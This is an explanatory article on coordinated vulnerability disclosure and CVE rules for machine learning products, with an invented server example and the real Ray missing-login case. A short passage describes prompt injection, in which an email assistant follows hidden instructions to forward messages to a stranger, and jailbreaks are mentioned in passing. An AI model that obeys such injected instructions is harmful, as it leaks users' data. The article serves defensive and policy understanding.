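# Vulnerability disclosure and CVE records for machine learning products

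## How a reported flaw becomes a public record

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a security flaw privately to a product's supplier and agreeing with the supplier when and how to make it public. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program keeps a public catalogue of disclosed flaws and gives each one an identifier, the CVE ID, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. Both were first developed for ordinary software. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*. The CVE Program is more than 25 years old.

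Researchers and suppliers now also use vulnerability disclosure and CVE records for machine learning products, which are software that trains, stores or runs machine learning models or acts on their output. The CVE catalogue is growing fast. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported more than 67,000 new CVEs in 2026 by mid-September, with AI adding to the rise. One disagreement recurs over machine learning products. A researcher shows that an attacker can take over a machine, and the supplier answers that the attack works only because the user chose an unsafe setting, which the supplier never promised to defend. Who settles that disagreement depends on how disclosure and the CVE Program work.

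### One report, from private message to scanner alert

Fernbox, a product invented for this example, is a server program that companies install to run machine learning models and answer requests over a network. A researcher discovers that its page for uploading new models accepts files without a password from anyone who can reach the server, and that a specially built file makes the server run commands the sender chose. This is remote code execution (RCE), the ability to run chosen code on someone else's machine over a network. An attacker who can do this can usually read the server's data, copy its models and try to break into neighbouring machines.

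CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process after a flaw is discovered into reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The researcher starts by looking for Fernbox's vulnerability disclosure policy, the page on which a supplier tells outsiders where to send reports and what testing it allows. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is a guide to writing such policies from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The agencies want suppliers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and to acknowledge reports within a set time, such as two to three business days. They also want a separate channel for these reports,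 because customer support staff may overlook a report or accidentally disclose it.

Fernbox's staff then triage the report by reproducing the flaw, judging how severe it is and deciding how fast to act. CISA and its partners advise staff who assess risk not to assume that customers have followed the supplier's hardening guidelines, which explain how to secure the product against attack. Under this advice, an analyst should not close the report just because Fernbox's manual tells customers to keep the server on a private network. The advice concerns urgency, and leaves open whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability if attackers can exploit it only when customers ignore the guidelines.

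The two sides next agree on a 90-day embargo, a period in which neither publishes anything while Fernbox prepares a fix. A supplier's policy may specify a fixed period, a minimum or maximum, or a starting point for negotiation, and the parties can adjust the length if the fix needs more testing. A longer embargo is not always safer, because attackers may find the same flaw on their own and every extra party who knows about it makes a leak more likely. The risk of a leak matters a good deal for machine learning, where dozens of products can contain the same library and all their suppliers need warning.

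Fernbox's developers write a new version in which the upload page requires a password, and they search the rest of the program for the same kind of mistake. The researcher checks that the fix works. Fernbox could now release the new version without mentioning the flaw, which CERT/CC calls a silent fix. CISA and its partners ask suppliers not to do this, because customers are much slower to install an update when nobody has told them what it fixes.

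Meanwhile, Fernbox reserves an identifier for the flaw, CVE-1900-0001 (the CVE Program sets the prefix "CVE-1900-" aside for examples). It can do this because it is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that may assign CVE IDs within a stated scope, here its own products. If the researcher had found two flaws that Fernbox could fix independently, each should have had its own ID. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for September, members reaffirmed this principle and planned to make it mandatory, because scoring, scanning, incident response and attack tracking work better when each ID refers to a single flaw.

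On the agreed day, Fernbox publishes an advisory, a notice on its website that gives the affected versions, the possible harm and the fix. The CVE record, the public entry for the ID, should follow within a day and must follow within three. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the record must name at least one product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and cite at least one public source other than itself. Publication changes the record's state from Reserved to Published (CVE Program, 2020). A third state, Rejected, marks an ID that its CNA has withdrawn and that nobody should use any more. Customers occasionally see an ID in an advisory before its record is published, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* calls "Reserved but Public".

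The advisory also carries a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10:

| Score | Band |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.1 to 3.9 | Low |
| 4.0 to 6.9 | Medium |
| 7.0 to 8.9 | High |
| 9.0 to 10 | Critical |

A flaw that lets any stranger on the network take over a server, as Fernbox's does, would normally fall in the critical band.

A hospital runs the old version of Fernbox. The hospital's vulnerability scanner compares the software on its machines with published records, finds a match and raises an alert, and an administrator installs the update. For the scanner to find a match, the record should identify the program in a form that software can read. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on such identifiers, told Starks that "a huge and growing percentage" of new records have no such identifier.

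The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may fill the gap, because it runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds details to CVE records. Since 15 April 2026, however, NIST has prioritized some records over others, according to its notice as quoted in NAESB's *Identification of Risk & Addressing in Prioritized Manner*. It prioritizes flaws in software that the US federal government uses or classes as critical, and flaws in the KEV catalog, CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. A flaw in a small machine learning server may well meet none of these criteria. The hospital could then run a vulnerable copy of Fernbox and get no alert, even though a correct CVE record exists.

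### What the CVE Program does and who runs it

The CVE Program names flaws but does not rank them by severity. CNAs can add a CVSS score to a record, but the program does not require one. The program also does not impose a disclosure policy. CNAs and researchers decide on embargoes, deadlines and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws), as long as a CNA's own policy does not stop it from following the assignment rules. The catalogue is also incomplete. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter, reported that in August 2026 CISA told US federal agencies that the CVE Program is not a comprehensive list of vulnerabilities and that they should also repair flaws missing from it. A product may have no CVE records because it is secure or because its supplier never asked for any.

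CNAs, which assign most CVE IDs, sit at the bottom of a hierarchy. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counted 510 of them in May 2026. Many are suppliers that cover their own products, and others are research groups, bug bounty companies and national response teams. Organisations called Roots recruit, train and supervise CNAs and handle escalated disputes. A Root that answers to no other Root is a Top-Level Root and reports directly to the CVE Board, which sets the rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* named only two Top-Level Roots in April 2026: CISA, which sponsors the programme, and MITRE, the US nonprofit that runs it. ENISA, a Root since 2025, hoped to become a Top-Level Root by early 2027.

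CISA's branch covers industrial control systems and medical devices, and MITRE's covers nearly everything else, so a dispute over a machine learning product will usually escalate through MITRE's branch. The CVE Program lists Google and Red Hat among the Roots in that branch. Each branch has at least one CNA of last resort (CNA-LR), which can assign an ID when no other CNA covers the product or when a Root directs it to.

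### When the supplier refuses or stays silent

If Fernbox never replies, the researcher can write again or turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC or CISA, which can check the report, contact the supplier and manage a case that involves several companies. A coordinator may also be able to supply the ID. CERT/CC is a CNA, but according to its *What is CVE?*, it generally assigns IDs only for flaws it coordinates directly. The researcher can also publish without the supplier's agreement, which no CVE rule forbids.

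How the ID is assigned then depends on whether Fernbox is a CNA. If it is not, the researcher can request an ID from the CNA-LR that MITRE operates. MITRE prefers that the supplier make the request, but it accepts one from the finder when the supplier is unwilling or cannot be reached. It will not take over the coordination, and it does not publish a record until the flaw is public.

If Fernbox is a CNA, it has the right of first refusal, meaning it gets the first chance to assign a CVE ID because it is the CNA with the most appropriate scope. Some CNAs decline. CyberScoop quoted a description of a finder approaching a CNA and being told, "Oh, that's not a vulnerability." If the flaw is public and the CNA declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a Root must decide for itself whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If the Root decides that it is, it must have another CNA or a CNA-LR assign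 the ID. If the flaw is still private and the CNA rejects the report, the finder has to go through the programme's dispute process.

A vendor's refusal to write a CVE record hurts customers even when the finder wins the dispute. MITRE treats a refused case like any other request in its queue, and it described 2026 as a year of substantial challenges, largely because of AI. Its CNA-LR aims to cover many flaws rather than describe each one fully, so it often leaves out the CVSS score and weakness classification. The resulting record is likely to be less detailed than one written by the people who know the product best.

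Suppliers can dispute a record before or after it is published. In MITRE's experience, disputes after publication are more common, often because the supplier had no process for handling reports or because communication failed. A published record may carry a Disputed tag with an explanation, and it remains valid while tagged.

### The definition of a vulnerability

All these decisions rest on the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, which is "one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited" to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means an attacker can read secret information, make unauthorised changes or stop a system from running. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy."

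Because of that last phrase, a supplier's threat model can affect the answer. In a threat model, the supplier states which attackers, settings and uses it built the product to withstand. This usually implies a trust boundary, which separates the people and components the designers rely on from all others. If Fernbox's documentation reserves uploads for administrators, a stranger's upload breaks an explicit policy. If Fernbox instead documents that everyone who can reach the server is inside the trust boundary, and tells customers to keep strangers off the network, it can argue that the researcher broke no policy.

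The word "implicit" limits that argument. Customers may reasonably expect that a server will not run a stranger's commands, whatever the manual contains. This expectation is strongest for the default configuration, the settings a product has before the user changes anything. A customer who installs Fernbox and finds the upload page already open to the network has made no unsafe choice, unlike a customer who switched a password off. The CVE rules treat these two situations differently, and much of the argument in real cases is about which one applies.

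### The layers of a machine learning product

Even when everyone agrees that a flaw exists, it may be unclear whose product contains it, because a machine learning product combines parts that often come from different suppliers.

| Layer | What it is | Who can fix a flaw in it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The library that developers use to build, train and run models, such as PyTorch or Keras | The framework's maintainers, after which every product that contains it needs an update |
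| Model file | The stored form of a trained model, which in some formats can carry code | Whoever published the file can replace it; the framework's maintainers can restrict what happens when it opens |
| Trained model | The learned numbers, or weights, and the behaviour they produce | The developer that trained it, usually through more training and seldom with certainty |
| Application | The program that passes input to a model and uses the output | The application's supplier |
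| Agent with tools | An application in which a model's output sets off actions, such as sending mail or running commands | The agent's supplier and the makers of the tools; users can limit permissions |
| Hosted service | Any of these, running on the supplier's own machines | The supplier alone |

Fernbox's flaw might be in the framework it uses to open model files. Fernbox could still put a password on its upload page, but the dangerous loading code would remain in every other product built on that framework. The CVE Program requires a supplier CNA in this position to notify the framework's maintainers and, if they are also a CNA, to give them the first chance to assign a CVE ID. One ID then covers all the products that share the faulty code.

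Prompt injection makes it even harder to assign responsibility for flaws in agents. In this attack, a language model reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if its user had given them. For example, an assistant that summarises email may open a message containing instructions to forward other messages to a stranger. Instructions and data reach a language model as the same stream of text, which makes a trust boundary between them hard to enforce. The application's supplier can blame the model, the model's developer can blame the permissions that the application granted, and both can blame the user who connected the mailbox.

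CNAs may not refuse an ID solely because a product uses AI or runs in the cloud. If every product in a record exists only as a hosted service, the record must carry a tag that indicates this. The supplier fixes such a service on its own machines, so customers have nothing to install, but they may still need to find out whether anyone accessed their data before the fix.

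## What the CVE rules say about settings, refusals and disputes

A CNA has to follow the CNA Operational Rules when it decides whether Fernbox's open upload page is a vulnerability. The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026 and covers settings in much more detail than the previous one. The CVE Program uses MUST for an obligation, SHOULD for a recommendation and MAY for a free choice, and almost every rule on settings is a SHOULD or a MAY. A Root has to review serious or repeated breaches, and the CVE Board can revoke a CNA's status. A CNA probably risks little by departing from one recommendation if it can explain why.

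The CVE Program is not allowed to apply new wording in its rules to IDs that a CNA has already assigned or records it has already published. This protection does not explicitly cover refusals, so a finder whose report was refused under the old wording may have grounds to ask again.

### Insecure defaults and documented changes

Version 4.1.0 of the CVE Program's rules, in force from May 2025, dealt with settings in two sentences. One recommended that CNAs treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities. The other recommended that they not treat a user's authorised change of settings as a vulnerability if it was well documented or commonly understood. Neither specified what makes a default insecure, or how much a warning in the manual counts. Version 4.2.0 keeps both recommendations and adds five clauses. It also warns that decisions about defaults can be complicated and may lead to more disputes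 than others.

| Clause | Situation | What the CNA does | In version 4.1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.3 | The default settings are insecure | Should treat them as a vulnerability | Yes |
| 4.1.3.1 | Any decision about defaults | Must make a reasonable effort to understand them; should consider the documentation, general knowledge and common uses | No |
| 4.1.3.2 | A default has security effects that are surprising or poorly documented | Should treat it as a vulnerability | No |
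| 4.1.3.3 | A default lets an attacker exploit the product directly | Should treat it as a vulnerability | No |
| 4.1.3.4 | A default is widely known and consistently well documented | May decide that it is not a vulnerability | No |
| 4.1.3.5 | An authorised user makes a well-documented or commonly understood change | Should not treat the change as a vulnerability | Yes |
| 4.1.3.6 | The supplier calls its default a vulnerability, or changes the default to address one | Should agree with the supplier | No |

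If a company installs Fernbox and starts it without changing the settings, the server accepts connections from the whole network and the upload page requires no password. An attacker needs nothing more, so under 4.1.3.3 a CNA should treat this insecure default as a vulnerability.

Suppose instead that Fernbox requires a password when installed. Its manual describes a test mode that switches the password off, and warns customers to use the mode only on an isolated machine. An administrator turns on test mode on a public server, and an attacker takes the server over. The damage is the same, but the administrator was authorised to make the change and the manual explained it. Under 4.1.3.5, a CNA should not treat the change as a vulnerability.

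Fernbox's position would be weaker if the second example were slightly different. If the manual recommended test mode for faster uploads and never mentioned the password, the change would not be well documented. If a stranger's file switched test mode on, no authorised user would have made the change.

Clause 4.1.3.5 also applies only when the changed setting itself creates the danger. A supplier cannot rely on it merely by showing that an attack needs a non-default setting. Suppose a customer turns on an optional image viewer that contains a programming error, and the error lets attackers run commands. Turning on the viewer is a legitimate choice, but the error is still a flaw in Fernbox's code, and the CNA has to judge it separately.

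The hardest case is a dangerous default that comes with a clear warning. Fernbox might leave its upload page open while telling customers throughout the manual to keep the server on a private network. Clause 4.1.3.3 recommends treating this as a vulnerability, and 4.1.3.4 permits not treating it as one. The rules do not rank the two clauses, so two CNAs could reach opposite decisions and both comply.

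Clause 4.1.3.4 is the biggest gain for suppliers in the new version, because the old one had no such exception, but it is hard to satisfy. The warning has to be consistent, and it isn't if the security page forbids public access while the installation guide shows customers how to open the server to the internet. The default also has to be widely known, which the supplier of a young product with new users every month may struggle to show. A CNA should also look at common uses, because if thousands of customers run Fernbox on public servers, the warning has evidently not reached them.

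### The weight of the supplier's opinion

A supplier's view counts for more when it admits a flaw than when it denies one. Under 4.1.1, if a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. The rules don't recommend agreeing with a supplier that decides there is none. A supplier that is a CNA still gets to decide first, but others need not defer to its opinion after that.

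Clause 4.1.3.6 extends this to changed defaults. If Fernbox responds to the report by requiring a password in its next version, other CNAs should accept that the old default was a vulnerability. Fernbox could try to avoid this by describing the password as general hardening that addresses no particular flaw. The CVE Program's dispute policy, under which a patch does not prove that a vulnerability existed, partly supports that argument. A changed default is good evidence for the finder, but the supplier's explanation matters too.

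### Deciding whether to assign an ID

Once a CNA accepts that a vulnerability exists, it should assign an ID under 4.2.2 if the flaw is in its scope and is public or soon will be. It should also disclose the flaw and assign an ID if the flaw could do significant harm, or if anyone besides the CNA and the supplier has to act or assess the risk. Flaws that involve settings usually meet this last condition, because customers control their own settings. Because 4.2.2 applies only after the vulnerability has been accepted, it doesn't help a finder whose supplier denies that there is one.

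4.4.2 recommends that a CNA in doubt ask others, such as fellow CNAs or its Root. If it still cannot decide after a reasonable, good-faith effort, 4.4.3 recommends that it assign an ID so that people can at least identify and discuss the issue. 4.4.3 applies only when the CNA itself is unsure, so it does not apply if Fernbox's staff are certain that the manual protects them, however many outsiders disagree. It is more likely to matter when the decision passes to a Root or an outside CNA that sees merit on both sides.

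The ban in 4.2.3 on refusing an ID because a product uses AI is also narrower than it looks. The technology may not be the *sole* basis for a decision, so a CNA can refuse if it has another reason. The CNA policy that OpenAI (2025) published for its own products excludes several kinds of problem:

- **Model safety problems.** These include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its developer's restrictions.
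- **Server-side flaws.** OpenAI generally assigns no IDs for flaws on its own machines.
- **Misconfigurations.** OpenAI assigns no IDs for these, and the policy does not define the word.
- **Defense-in-depth fixes.** These are changes that add an extra layer of protection.

Rule 4.2.3 forbids a ban on cloud products, and OpenAI's exclusion of server-side flaws comes close to one. However, the word "generally" allows exceptions, and OpenAI can point out that customers have nothing to install. Its exclusion of misconfigurations fits the CVE rules if it means mistakes by customers, but conflicts with 4.1.3 if it also covers insecure defaults in software that OpenAI distributes. Rules 4.1.6, on evading imperfect detection, and 4.2.14, on specifications that many products share, also matter for particular AI products.

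### Refusals and the 72-hour limits

When a flaw is already public, the decision on whether to assign an ID passes to a Root if the CNA refuses, does not respond within 72 hours, or has announced in advance that it will not assign IDs for that kind of flaw. OpenAI's list of exclusions looks like such an announcement, so a researcher who has published a flaw it excludes could probably go straight to a Root.

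If the Root finds a vulnerability, it must arrange an ID within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. The clause sets no deadline if the Root finds none.

People also disagree about when the 72-hour period for assigning an ID starts. According to the minutes of a January 2026 CVE Board meeting, it is meant to start only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists. On that reading, a supplier could study a report for weeks without missing the deadline. But the rule gives a CNA 72 hours to respond and does not mention a prior determination, and the August revision left that wording unchanged. Participants at the meeting acknowledged that ambiguous language was causing misunderstandings about these timelines.

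They were discussing a real dispute, which the minutes describe without naming the organisations. A researcher had reported a flaw to a supplier that was a CNA, and the supplier did not consider it a vulnerability. Another CNA took up the researcher's case with MITRE, the Top-Level Root. MITRE put the two CNAs in touch, and the second CNA eventually published a record for the flaw.

Finders have a harder time when the flaw is still private, because they must then dispute a CNA's finding that there is no vulnerability. Version 4.1.0 required a dispute even when the CNA agreed that the flaw was real but chose not to assign an ID. Under version 4.2.0, a finder that is a CNA with a suitable scope can assign the ID in that situation or ask a CNA-LR to do so.

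After a CNA refuses a request, a finder who has published the flaw can insist that a Root review the case, but one who has kept it private has to start with the same CNA. This gives finders a reason to publish, although coordinated disclosure depends on their willingness to wait.

Version 4.2.0 does help finders in another way, because 3.2.4.2 requires each CNA to offer a way to request an ID without accepting terms that would interfere with assigning it or publishing the record. If Fernbox took reports only through a bug bounty site that forbids researchers to publish without its consent, Fernbox would waive its right of first refusal, and the researcher could ask another CNA. Fernbox could keep the bounty site as long as it also offered a route without those terms. Without this rule, a supplier could dismiss a report as a configuration problem and still use its terms to stop the researcher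 from publishing.

### How a dispute proceeds

Anyone may dispute a CNA's decision about a vulnerability or an ID, or the content of a record. The procedure comes from version 1.0 of the dispute policy, which the CVE Program (2022) established in September 2022. The 2026 rules still refer disputes to a policy with the same title.

1. The disputing party writes down its reasons and sends them to the CNA with evidence, such as engineering findings or the product's security policy.
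2. The CNA acknowledges the dispute in writing within three business days.
3. The CNA consults the people involved and decides within another five business days. If it needs longer, it has to tell the parties.
4. If the extension exceeds 15 business days, the dispute can go to the Root, which agrees a timetable with the CNA.
5. A party that rejects the CNA's decision can escalate to the Root and then to the Top-Level Root, which follow the same steps.
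6. The Council of Roots, a joint body above the separate branches, may then take the case.

The Council chooses its own cases and expects to hear very few. It cannot take a case until the Top-Level Root's branch has finished handling the dispute. If it takes the case, its decision is final, and if it declines, the Top-Level Root's decision stands. Without extensions, each level takes eight business days, so a dispute that passes through a CNA, a Root and a Top-Level Root should take about five weeks.

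One of the policy's examples closely resembles an argument over configuration. A CNA-LR publishes a record based on a researcher's claim, the developer replies that the software is behaving as intended, and the evidence is inconclusive. The developer may then dispute the record. If the dispute is valid but the CNA will not change the record, a CNA-LR adds the Disputed tag and explains why. A CNA-LR can also publish a record with the tag already on it when people agree that a bug exists but disagree about whether it is a vulnerability.

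Rejecting a record withdraws its ID. A CNA may reject a published record if it concludes that there is no vulnerability, or for routine reasons such as a duplicate ID, and it must explain why. One record for Ray, a system for running machine learning work across many computers, was rejected. A record tagged as disputed, however, keeps its ID and details, so scanners can still match it, and members of the CVE Program must show the tag and the explanation wherever they display the record. A supplier that blames the user's settings can therefore show customers its objection without hiding the flaw from them.

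### How often disputes lead to rejection

In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), CVE Board member Tod Beardsley counted disputed and rejected CVE records. The first, second and fourth columns of figures below are his, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Year in the CVE ID | All records | Still disputed in January 2026 | Disputed, as a share of all records | Rejected after a dispute | Rejected, as a share of both groups of disputed records |
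|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 0.41% | 17 | 12% |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 0.27% | 82 | 44% |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 0.30% | 18 | 13% |

The last column assumes that the rejected records are separate from those still disputed, as Beardsley's label "disputed-today" suggests. In the text, however, Beardsley seems to include the 18 rejected records for 2025 in the 120, which gives 15% instead of 13%. Either way, 2024 stands out because it had the fewest records still in dispute but more than four times as many rejections after a dispute as 2023 or 2025. Beardsley calls it the true outlier but does not explain it.

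Most rejections do not result from a public argument. CNAs withdrew 1,545 (94%) of the 1,648 rejected IDs for 2025 before publishing a record, typically because they had found a duplicate or decided that the bug was not a vulnerability.

Disputed records may be rare because most records are sound. Beardsley also suggests that the dispute process may be so laborious that people use it only when they are really annoyed. The counts can't show which explanation is right, because they include only existing records. They miss cases where a supplier refuses an ID and the finder gives up, since those cases never produce a disputed record.

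### A maintainer's complaint

The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks, had a dispute over a refusal in 2026. Project lead Daniel Stenberg described it in *a CVE dispute*. The project is a CNA and had published 57 vulnerabilities of its own since becoming one.

Before curl trusts a server, it checks that the server's certificate matches the name in the web address. The check could go wrong if the name began with a dot. The internet's naming system does not allow such names, so someone would normally have to define one on the user's machine. Curl's developers fixed the bug in December 2025 and decided that an attack was too unlikely to deserve a CVE ID. The person who reported it disagreed and took the dispute to MITRE.

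MITRE first contacted the curl project on 10 February 2026, and Stenberg explained the decision and linked to the original discussion. MITRE asked for the reasons again on 28 May and 15 June, and got much the same answer both times. On 24 June, MITRE agreed with curl that the bug was not a vulnerability, noting that an attacker would need local access and privileges.

The case took 134 days at a level where the policy allows eight business days unless the parties are told that more time is needed. The delay hurt the finder as much as the project. Neither could easily escalate the case, because MITRE was already the Top-Level Root and the Council of Roots has to wait for the branch to finish. The repeated questions are consistent with a complaint Board members had made in January, that the CVE Program coordinates largely through email threads, which make it hard to track a case and its history.

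Stenberg also objects to the work that unnecessary records create. He estimates that curl's code library is installed in around thirty billion places, and each new CVE sets off work for security teams all over the world. The curl project does not pay for that work, so he thinks it has a duty not to raise alarms over theoretical problems. This is a reasonable argument against assigning an ID whenever anyone is in doubt, especially for software as common as curl and attacks as unlikely as this one. It is much weaker for server software that thousands of customers have left open to the internet, because those customers need to know about the problem.

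### AI companies as CNAs

AI companies can take part in the CVE Program as suppliers, by assigning IDs for their own products, or as researchers, by assigning IDs for flaws they find in other people's products. In April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik argued that AI companies "should be better represented" in the program. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had both roles:

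- **OpenAI** has been a CNA for its own products since at least November 2025, the date of its policy.
- **Anthropic** became a CNA for its own software on 28 July 2026, as reported by Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*.
- **Both companies** also received temporary CNA status to assign IDs for flaws that their models find in certain software, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

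Other companies that build or sell AI are CNAs. Microsoft has long been a major one. AISLE (2026), which sells AI tools for managing vulnerabilities, announced on 22 July that it had become a CNA for its own products. A company with supplier status decides first on reports about its own products, including reports of problems that it would rather blame on users.

The temporary status is part of a six-month trial described in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. The trial aims to handle more discoveries than the existing process was designed for. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 findings to software maintainers, who had patched 629 of them. Cerkovnik told a conference that the program may need people with AI expertise in its leadership, according to Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from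 Congress* (2026).

The pilot requires the AI companies to provide evidence that others can reproduce, have a human check each finding and notify the supplier before going public. They may not assign an ID for a product whose supplier is a CNA, so they cannot use the pilot to overrule a refusal by Microsoft, for example. If the supplier is not a CNA, the AI company has to tell the supplier that it can get an ID from a CNA of its choice. If no other CNA has acted after 72 hours, the AI company can assign the ID and publish the record itself. This will probably affect small open-source projects most, since many of them are not CNAs.

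The pilot also asks the companies to consider how people actually use a product. Even if nothing technical stops a customer from exposing the product to attackers, the company should not assign an ID when that kind of installation is "unsupported or lacks meaningful real-world security relevance". Complaints at an online forum in July 2026 show why this filter is useful. According to notes published by the CVE Program (2026), participants complained about duplicates, false positives and findings that ignore a product's threat model, and some had seen the number of reports grow tenfold or more.

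The filter seems to conflict with 4.4.3, which recommends assigning an ID when a CNA cannot decide. Suppose Fernbox is not a CNA, and an AI company's model discovers the open upload page. The manual describes any installation outside a private network as unsupported. The AI company should not assign an ID under the pilot's filter, but under the CNA rules it should treat a default that allows direct attack as a vulnerability, and should assign an ID if it remains unsure.

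The pilot document does not resolve the conflict. It states that the pilot supplements rather than replaces the CNA rules, which favours assigning the ID. However, it lists the filter among its minimum requirements, while the CNA rules that favour assigning the ID are only recommendations. The same list also recommends an ID for every public disclosure that meets the program's criteria, whatever its severity.

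A company could reconcile these instructions by using the filter only when an exposed installation is clearly unrealistic, and following 4.4.3 otherwise. But because of the word "or", the filter can also be read more broadly, to cover any unsupported installation. The supplier decides what it supports, so Fernbox could keep its open upload page out of the catalogue by stating in its manual that exposed servers are unsupported, even if thousands of customers had exposed theirs.

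The pilot document also encourages companies to avoid this by stating in the CVE record which settings, exposure and login requirements an attack depends on. Fernbox's customers could then check whether the flaw affects them, and those who keep the server on a private network could safely give the flaw a lower priority.

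## Ray: one missing login and three CVE records

Ray is open-source software that spreads machine learning work, such as training models and answering requests, across many computers. It began at UC Berkeley and has had more than 237 million downloads, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*. The company Anyscale developed Ray and sells a hosted version.

Ray runs programs across a group of computers called a cluster. A user sends a job, which is a program or command, to the cluster's head node, which distributes the work. Users can submit jobs through the Jobs API, which is part of Ray's web dashboard. Until version 2.52.0 came out in November 2025, open-source Ray had no built-in login, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over the network could submit a job and the cluster would run it.

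Ray has to run code that people send it, and its developers left access control to customers, telling them for years to run clusters only on networks the customers control. Ray is a real example of the hardest case under the CVE rules, a dangerous default that comes with a clear warning.

MITRE, GitHub and VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, each assigned one of the three CVE IDs.

| CVE ID | Flaw | Published | Assigned by | Score | Outcome |
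|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-48022 | Ray runs jobs without checking who sent them | 28 November 2023 | MITRE | 9.8 (CVSS 3.1) | Published with a Disputed tag |
| CVE-2025-34351 | Ray's new login is off by default | 27 November 2025 | VulnCheck | 9.3 (CVSS 4.0) | Rejected on 2 December 2025 |
| CVE-2025-62593 | A web page can send jobs to Ray on a developer's own computer | 26 November 2025 | GitHub | 9.4 (CVSS 4.0) | Published and fixed |

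### The first record and Anyscale's defence

In late 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported flaws in Ray that received five CVE IDs. Anyscale fixed four of the flaws. The fifth was the missing login, which Berenice Flores Garcia of Bishop Fox had described. TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* quoted her warning that strangers could submit and delete jobs, read sensitive information and possibly take over every machine in a cluster.

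Anyscale disputed this report. The CVE Program's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) is tagged Disputed and gives the company's position that Ray is "not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment". CISA, which adds details to other organisations' records, gave the flaw the 9.8 score in the record, assuming that the attacker can reach Ray over a network. MITRE did not score the flaw.

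Anyscale explained its reasoning in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), two days after the record appeared. Ray exists to provide remote code execution "as-a-service", so a person who can send requests to the dashboard can already have the cluster run any code. If a programming error lets the same person run code by another route, they gain nothing. For this reason, Anyscale described even the four flaws it fixed as bugs rather than vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's rule 4.1.2 supports this reasoning, since under it a CNA should not treat a behaviour as a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access.

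If everyone inside a cluster can run code, the cluster's safety depends on who can get in. Anyscale therefore draws the trust boundary around the whole cluster and expects customers to enforce it with firewalls or private networks. Some customers can realistically do this. Red Hat, for example, builds a "controlled network environment" for Ray into its OpenShift AI platform, although it includes authentication as well as isolation.

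Anyscale also feared that a login would make customers less safe, because they might trust it too much and stop protecting their networks, leaving them with a "facade of security". This worry had some basis. The login that Ray eventually received uses one shared password, called a token, which never expires. According to Ray's documentation, the software stores the token unencrypted by default and sends it unencrypted unless the customer protects the connection. Someone who can intercept an exposed cluster's traffic could steal the token and use it.

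Adding a login also had a practical drawback, because every machine in a cluster and every program that connects to it needs the same token. Anyscale considered the work complex and likely to break existing installations, according to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*.

Anyscale's reasoning is much stronger for the four bugs than for the missing login. People who can reach the dashboard have full control only because Ray does not check who they are, so that control cannot justify the lack of a check. SSH, the standard program for operating a computer remotely, also exists to run commands that people send, but it requires credentials first. Anyscale's own hosted clusters had authentication by March 2024.

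A private network also doesn't fully replace a login. Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* (2023) noted that the flaws threatened companies that exposed Ray, even if only to a local network. An attacker could submit jobs to a company's cluster from one infected office laptop.

Anyscale accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of defence, which it did two years later.

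### The ShadowRay campaigns

Oligo Security, which sells tools for detecting attacks on running software, reported on 26 March 2024 that attackers were using the missing login to take over Ray clusters. It named the flaw ShadowRay. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) published a second report, *ShadowRay 2.0*, on 18 November 2025. News coverage has sometimes confused the number of servers that attackers could reach with the number they took over.

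| | ShadowRay | ShadowRay 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks observed | February 2024, possibly from September 2023 | November 2025, possibly from September 2024 |
| Exposed to the internet | About 500 addresses, or a few thousand servers by a later account | More than 200,000 or 230,000 servers, including some decoys |
| Compromised | "Thousands" of servers, or "hundreds" of clusters | No total |

The figures for the first campaign are compatible, because one internet address may lead to a cluster of many machines. The start date is less certain. Oligo found that attackers had installed a cryptocurrency miner on 21 February 2024. Its claim of seven months of attacks has weaker support. It is based on an internet address linked to that miner, which had accepted connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023.

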